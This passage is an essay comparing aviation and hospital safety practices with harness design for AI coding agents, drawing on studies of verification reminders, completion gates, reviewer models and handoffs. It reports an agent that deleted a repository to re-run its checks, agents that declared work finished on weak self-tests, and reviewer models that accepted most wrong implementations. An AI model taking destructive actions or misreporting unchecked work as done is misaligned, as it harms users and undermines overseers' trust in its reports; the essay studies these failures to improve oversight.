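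Binding conditions need different handling from rules that agents are still trying to discover. When a problem is only half understood, the harness should keep the full record and have each writer summarise from that record instead of from the last summary. Models make more mistakes when they have more to read, but in Liu's worlds the benefit of seeing the full record outweighed this drawback.

Once a reviewer has established that an approval is missing, later agents have nothing left to work out, so the harness can copy the four fields unchanged through every handoff. The harness also needs a record of who may lift the condition and what counts as evidence that they have lifted it. Otherwise the vendor summary could stay blocked long after the security reviewers have approved it.

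## What the procedures require of trained people, and what agents have instead

In 2017 the crew of Air Canada 759 lined up to land on a taxiway with four aircraft on it, instead of on runway 28R. The tower had cleared them for the runway, and they had read the clearance back correctly. Seeing lights where they expected none, they asked the controller to confirm that they could land. The controller repeated the clearance and correctly added that nobody else was on 28R. The crew accepted this and continued until a United Airlines pilot radioed, "Where's this guy going? He's on the taxiway!" The controller then told them to abandon the landing.

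*Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations* (Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie, 2025) uses this exchange as an example of a shared misperception. The crew had followed the readback procedure and asked the right question. But the controller also needed to wonder why the crew could see lights on a supposedly empty runway, which no readback rule requires.

Regulators and hospitals wrote their procedures for people who have practised them, know the job, object when something looks wrong, are accountable for the result and work under supervision. Developers who give the same procedures to AI agents have to find substitutes for these conditions, which can be instructions in the prompt, further training of the model, or rules that the harness enforces.

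### Habits that survive stress

A checklist helps only if people still use it when they are busy. The National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which it had cited the crew's actions as a cause or a factor, and identified 302 errors. The largest group, 73 errors, were departures from procedure, mostly missed callouts and checklists that were skipped or done badly. In six of the ten take-off accidents, the crew had made checklist errors while taxiing. One Northwest Airlines crew took off from Detroit in 1987 without extending the flaps.

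Airline crews know their checklists, so the weak point was probably the habit of using them. Professions build such habits by rehearsal. Leonard and colleagues describe maternity teams walking through their unit to work out which people and equipment an emergency caesarean would need, and practising on a mannequin in front of a video camera. The teams also had a rule for signs of fetal distress that left very little to decide under pressure. A nurse could look at the problem alone for one minute, then had to bring in a colleague, and by the third minute had to be on the way to correcting it.

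Rehearsal doesn't guarantee the habit. The Swedish trauma staff with earlier simulation training closed no more loops than those without it. A habit can also keep people from using their judgment. On Swissair 111 in 1998, the first officer smelled smoke and said that they had to land at once. The captain was working through a checklist and replied that he didn't want to be interrupted so often. All 229 people on board died, though landing sooner might not have been possible.

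Agents don't panic, but they don't reliably check their work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 ways of getting coding agents to check theirs. Agents followed only 6% to 14% of their edits with a recognisable check before the next edit or the end of the run. When the harness sent a reminder worded as a user message after an edit, agents ran a command within two turns in at least 90% of cases.

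A reminder can replace the habit of checking, but it doesn't ensure that the agent checks the right thing. One agent confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked word substitutions that the task did not allow. Another confirmed that a database query gave the right output but not that it ran fast enough. If developers know in advance what needs checking, the harness can run the test after every edit, so the agent doesn't need the habit.

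### Knowledge that fills the gaps

Professionals can keep messages short because the listener fills in the rest, as controllers do when a pilot shortens a readback. But even close colleagues know less about each other's work than they think. At Kaiser's Orange County hospital, surgical teams began holding short briefings before operations, where the surgeon and the rest of the team told each other what they needed to know. The nurses wanted to know whether the surgeon was on call, because if so they would have to keep answering the surgeon's pager. Leonard and colleagues report that the surgeons were visibly surprised to learn how much this mattered, although some team members had worked together for years.

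A language model has extensive general knowledge of medicine and programming, but it lacks local knowledge, such as which customers a particular company calls "old" or what another agent built yesterday, unless someone puts this in its input. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, show what can happen without such local knowledge. They gave ten models 280 chains of 20 programming requests. The agent received each request in a fresh conversation, with the code left by earlier requests but no memory of those requests. On average, the models completed 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains ended with all the tests passing.

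Nine of the ten models failed most often because the agent broke something the request hadn't asked it to touch. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request, usually a test for a feature the agent itself had written. A programmer who had written the feature a week earlier would know it existed, but the agent may not.

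Further training is a poor way to give agents this kind of knowledge, because the knowledge differs between companies and changes from day to day. A prompt can supply it, so that every new copy of the agent starts with the same information. However, someone has to realize that a fact is worth including, and the Orange County surgeons had not realized that the information about their pagers was worth sharing.

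### Challenging a senior, and being heard

Of the 302 errors in the 37 accidents, 70 were failures by one crew member to notice or challenge another's mistake. Captains and crews made 51 poor tactical decisions, and nobody challenged 28 of them. Twenty of those 28 were failures to act, such as continuing an unstable approach instead of abandoning the landing. The National Transportation Safety Board says such failures are hard for a first officer to challenge because there is no clear moment to speak and the captain may take the question as an attack on his authority. It is much easier to point out that the captain has forgotten to switch on the transponder, because that is an error "whose correction is unarguable".

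From the early 1980s, airlines used crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate, share decisions and question each other. The GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, examined 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995. In about 15, it judged that pilots had not applied these principles correctly. Before a crash at Charlotte in 1994 that killed 37 people, the captain gave an incorrect order and the first officer did not question it.

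*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, a study of cockpit transcripts by Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), suggests that silence is rarer in such accidents than people often assume. Someone in the crew raised a safety concern in all but two of 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Sometimes the rest of the crew ignored the concern. Before TWA 514 hit Mount Weather, the first officer said, "I hate the altitude jumping around", and the captain did not respond to his concern.

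That remark was also easy to miss, because the speaker described a feeling about an instrument and didn't request any action. United Airlines therefore taught crews a few fixed phrases, such as "I'm concerned" and "this is unsafe", which Kaiser later adopted. Everyone learns that these phrases mean there is a serious problem and the listener must stop. They are standard phraseology for disagreement, and they only work if the senior person has learned them too.

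According to Noort and colleagues, crews responded better to concerns after crew resource management began, but also raised fewer of them, perhaps because they no longer had to repeat themselves. The improvement appeared mainly at airlines from countries where people are less inclined to accept unequal authority. They also report that crews responded better to captains' concerns than to those of junior crew. As printed, the test statistics for the overall improvement and for this difference are too small for the significance levels beside them, so both results need some caution. The study also covers only accidents, so it leaves out flights that landed safely after a first officer spoke up and the captain listened.

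Listening probably matters. *Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes an analysis of 412 incidents, found that responding well to concerns helped teams recover an accurate picture of their situation, which was associated with less severe outcomes. But there is no evidence that training crews reduces accidents. Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of crew resource management training in aviation and found that trainees liked it, learned from it and changed their behaviour, but could not establish an effect on safety. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006) covered 28 further accounts, some from medicine and the oil industry, and found mixed effects even on learning and behaviour. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) found positive attitudes and good knowledge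 in US naval aviation, but no evidence of fewer mishaps. Accidents are so rare that such studies could easily miss a real benefit.

### When an agent should hold its ground

Agents give way to others even though they have no captain to fear. The small model that answered medical questions often abandoned a correct answer after reading a peer's detailed wrong argument. Coding agents also tend to comply when their work is rejected. In one of Zhang and colleagues' designs, the harness automatically rejected an agent's first attempt to finish, whether or not the work was correct. Agents then changed files in at least 86% of the runs with such a rejection, although they would have solved about 55% of these tasks without any added checks. Some of the changes may have been harmless test files.

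Giving way to a false challenge did little damage in an experiment by Cuadron and Gupta, who sometimes told two models, at random, that correct work had failed verification. After about 98% of the unnecessary repair rounds, the work still passed its tests. A coding agent can run the code again to check that it works, while the model answering medical questions had only the other agent's argument to judge by. The models and tasks also differ, but the comparison suggests that an agent can take a challenge seriously without much harm if it can test it.

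Zhang and colleagues found mixed results on whether to hide an agent's reasoning from another agent that reviews its work. Hiding it might prevent a persuasive explanation from misleading the reviewer. On visual tasks such as games, human judges preferred the work more clearly when the reviewer had seen only the changes. On one of the two coding benchmarks, the reviewer helped more when it had also seen the full record of how the agent worked.

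An agent also needs a way to refuse. A developer can allow UNABLE as a reply, with a field for the reason, and have the harness pass it to someone who can change the instruction. Further training could reward a model for keeping a correct answer under pressure, or for asking when an instruction has two meanings. It would also have to penalise needless questions, or the model might keep asking until time runs out, as agents did in the bomb game. Neither change helps if the agent at the other end responds as the Air Canada controller did. The harness can require an answer to every objection, but it can't easily check whether the answer deals with the problem.

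### Responsibility for the outcome

When the Kaiser hospital in Fontana changed how it sent frail patients to nursing facilities, it relied partly on keeping its staff responsible for them. Staff began calling the move a transfer instead of a discharge, to make clear that they still had a duty to the patient. Until the doctor completed the checklist, the patient stayed under that doctor's care, which Leonard and colleagues call "a clear incentive" to get it right.

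Responsibility did not produce steady compliance. Before the change, nurses checked the patient's blood-thinning medicines in 24% of cases. In three successive periods over the next 11 weeks, the share was 48%, 29% and 100%. The hospital changed several things at once, so we can't tell from these figures how much the sense of responsibility contributed.

An agent can't lose a licence or lie awake over a patient, and its conversation has often ended by the time the consequences appear. In Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests, agents' mistakes carried over into later requests, and agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. The agents had declared each request finished because their own tests passed, and had hidden nothing, but those tests barely lowered the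 chance of a mistake.

A prompt can make an agent the owner of a task, which helps by settling who does the work. The coding pairs that Mediratta and colleagues studied did better when it was clear which agent would write the disputed code. But assigning ownership doesn't make the agent care whether the work is right. Training might make models more likely to keep a promise, if developers can compare what the agent promised with what it did.

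The harness can also reproduce part of the Fontana rule by keeping a task open until the required evidence exists, such as a passing test or a recorded approval. The rule was a barrier for the doctor and also a reason to take care, but for the agent it is mainly a barrier, so the required evidence has to be hard to produce with poor work. A person or company still has to answer for any failures.

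### Supervision that corrects drift

People gradually stop following procedures if nobody notices. A 1991 checklist study for the FAA, which the National Transportation Safety Board quotes, found flight crews who admitted not using checklists when they were expected to. Airlines use check flights and inspectors to correct this, and the I-PASS programme had senior doctors observe residents' handoffs and give feedback.

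An agent's habits don't decay over months in this way, although its behaviour can change when a developer replaces the model or edits the prompt. It can also go wrong within a single task. Zhang and colleagues compared four levels of checking that a harness might use:

- **Initial instructions** tell the agent at the start to test its work and fix any faults.
- **Reminders** tell it to check recent changes while it is working.
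- **Completion gates** stop it when it tries to finish and make it check again, or simply reject the work.
- **Independent review** gives the work to another model, which can run its own tests but can't edit anything. It reports faults for the first agent to repair.

The study tested seven models, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, on two coding benchmarks. Without added checks, the models solved 55% of tasks on Terminal-Bench and 71% on SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the average change in percentage points. Each range covers the different versions of that level.

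| Level | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost relative to no added checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Completion gates | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48 to 1.76 times when the harness rejected the work |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

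Individual models differed widely from the averages. Instructions in the system prompt, where developers put standing guidance, raised MiniMax-M2.5's score on SWE-bench Verified by 12.6 points. The same instructions in the user's message lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's score on Terminal-Bench by 8.3 points. Each benchmark had only about 30 tasks, with three attempts at each. One extra success therefore moves a model's score by about a point, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

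Completion gates are the clearest example of enforcement without judgment. The harness can force an agent to check its work again, but the agent may miss the same problem again. A reviewer can try a new test. In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had written a search pattern to find dates in log files and judged it correct. The reviewer tried a line in which the date came before the IP address, and the pattern missed the date. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed the task.

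Cuadron and Gupta's result about reviewers was much less encouraging. They showed each of their ten models correct and incorrect implementations of the same requests and asked it to judge whether each implementation was correct. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, while the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

The two findings are compatible. An agent had already submitted all of the wrong implementations in Cuadron and Gupta's study as finished, so their mistakes were likely to be hard to see. Cuadron and Gupta also scored the reviewer's verdict, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured the final work after repairs. A reviewer that misses many faults can still help by finding a few, as long as its false alarms don't lead the agent to spoil good work. It makes sense to have another model suggest tests and point out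 possible faults, but much less sense to have the harness block or approve an action solely on that model's verdict.

A reliable outside check helps more. When the work on a request failed a hidden set of tests, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Starting a new conversation without the message did not help. In further experiments with two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare rejection for three rounds. Telling the agent what is wrong helps, as it does when a controller corrects a pilot's readback.

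With such checks, each chain took 47 to 294 more model calls, depending on the model, and the share of chains in which the agent broke a working test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. Most developers also don't have a hidden set of correct tests for every request.

### A rule for every copy

Agents arguably need less of this support than people do. An airline has to train thousands of pilots in a new phrase, test them on it and correct those who go back to the old one. A developer can give every copy of an agent a new rule at once by editing one prompt. The harness can also reject a message that lacks a required field, however busy or senior its sender is.

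Ordinary software can check the form of a exchange: whether a readback arrived, whether a message contains a unit and a time limit, and whether the authorised party has recorded an approval. Human controllers often depart from the prescribed wording, but a harness can reject every message that breaks the format, much as AECP's harness rejected modules that did not match their stated interfaces.

But giving every copy a rule doesn't ensure that every copy follows it well, as the uneven results for initial instructions show. That is a reason to enforce rules about form in the harness rather than in the prompt. A rule can also do harm, and a bad one reaches every copy as quickly as a good one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, an agent instructed to verify its work deleted a repository so that it could test again. This removed a component the task required, so the agent failed a task it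 had passed without the instruction.

The argument doesn't hold for judgments about content. A message can have every field filled in and still refer to the wrong customers. First officers hesitated on questions like whether a captain should abandon a landing, and the reviewing models did little better than chance on questions like whether a finished program does what the user wanted. Training can help where examples have clear right answers, such as readbacks that researchers deliberately made faulty. Reliable examples of a sound decision to overrule a colleague are much harder to collect.

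Developers can sometimes replace a judgment with a mechanical check by giving the harness access to the relevant facts. Software that compared Air Canada 759's position with its assigned runway could have detected the mistake even though the crew and the controller agreed. People can still overlook a warning, as the tower staff at Haneda did, but a harness can block the command without relying on anyone to notice.
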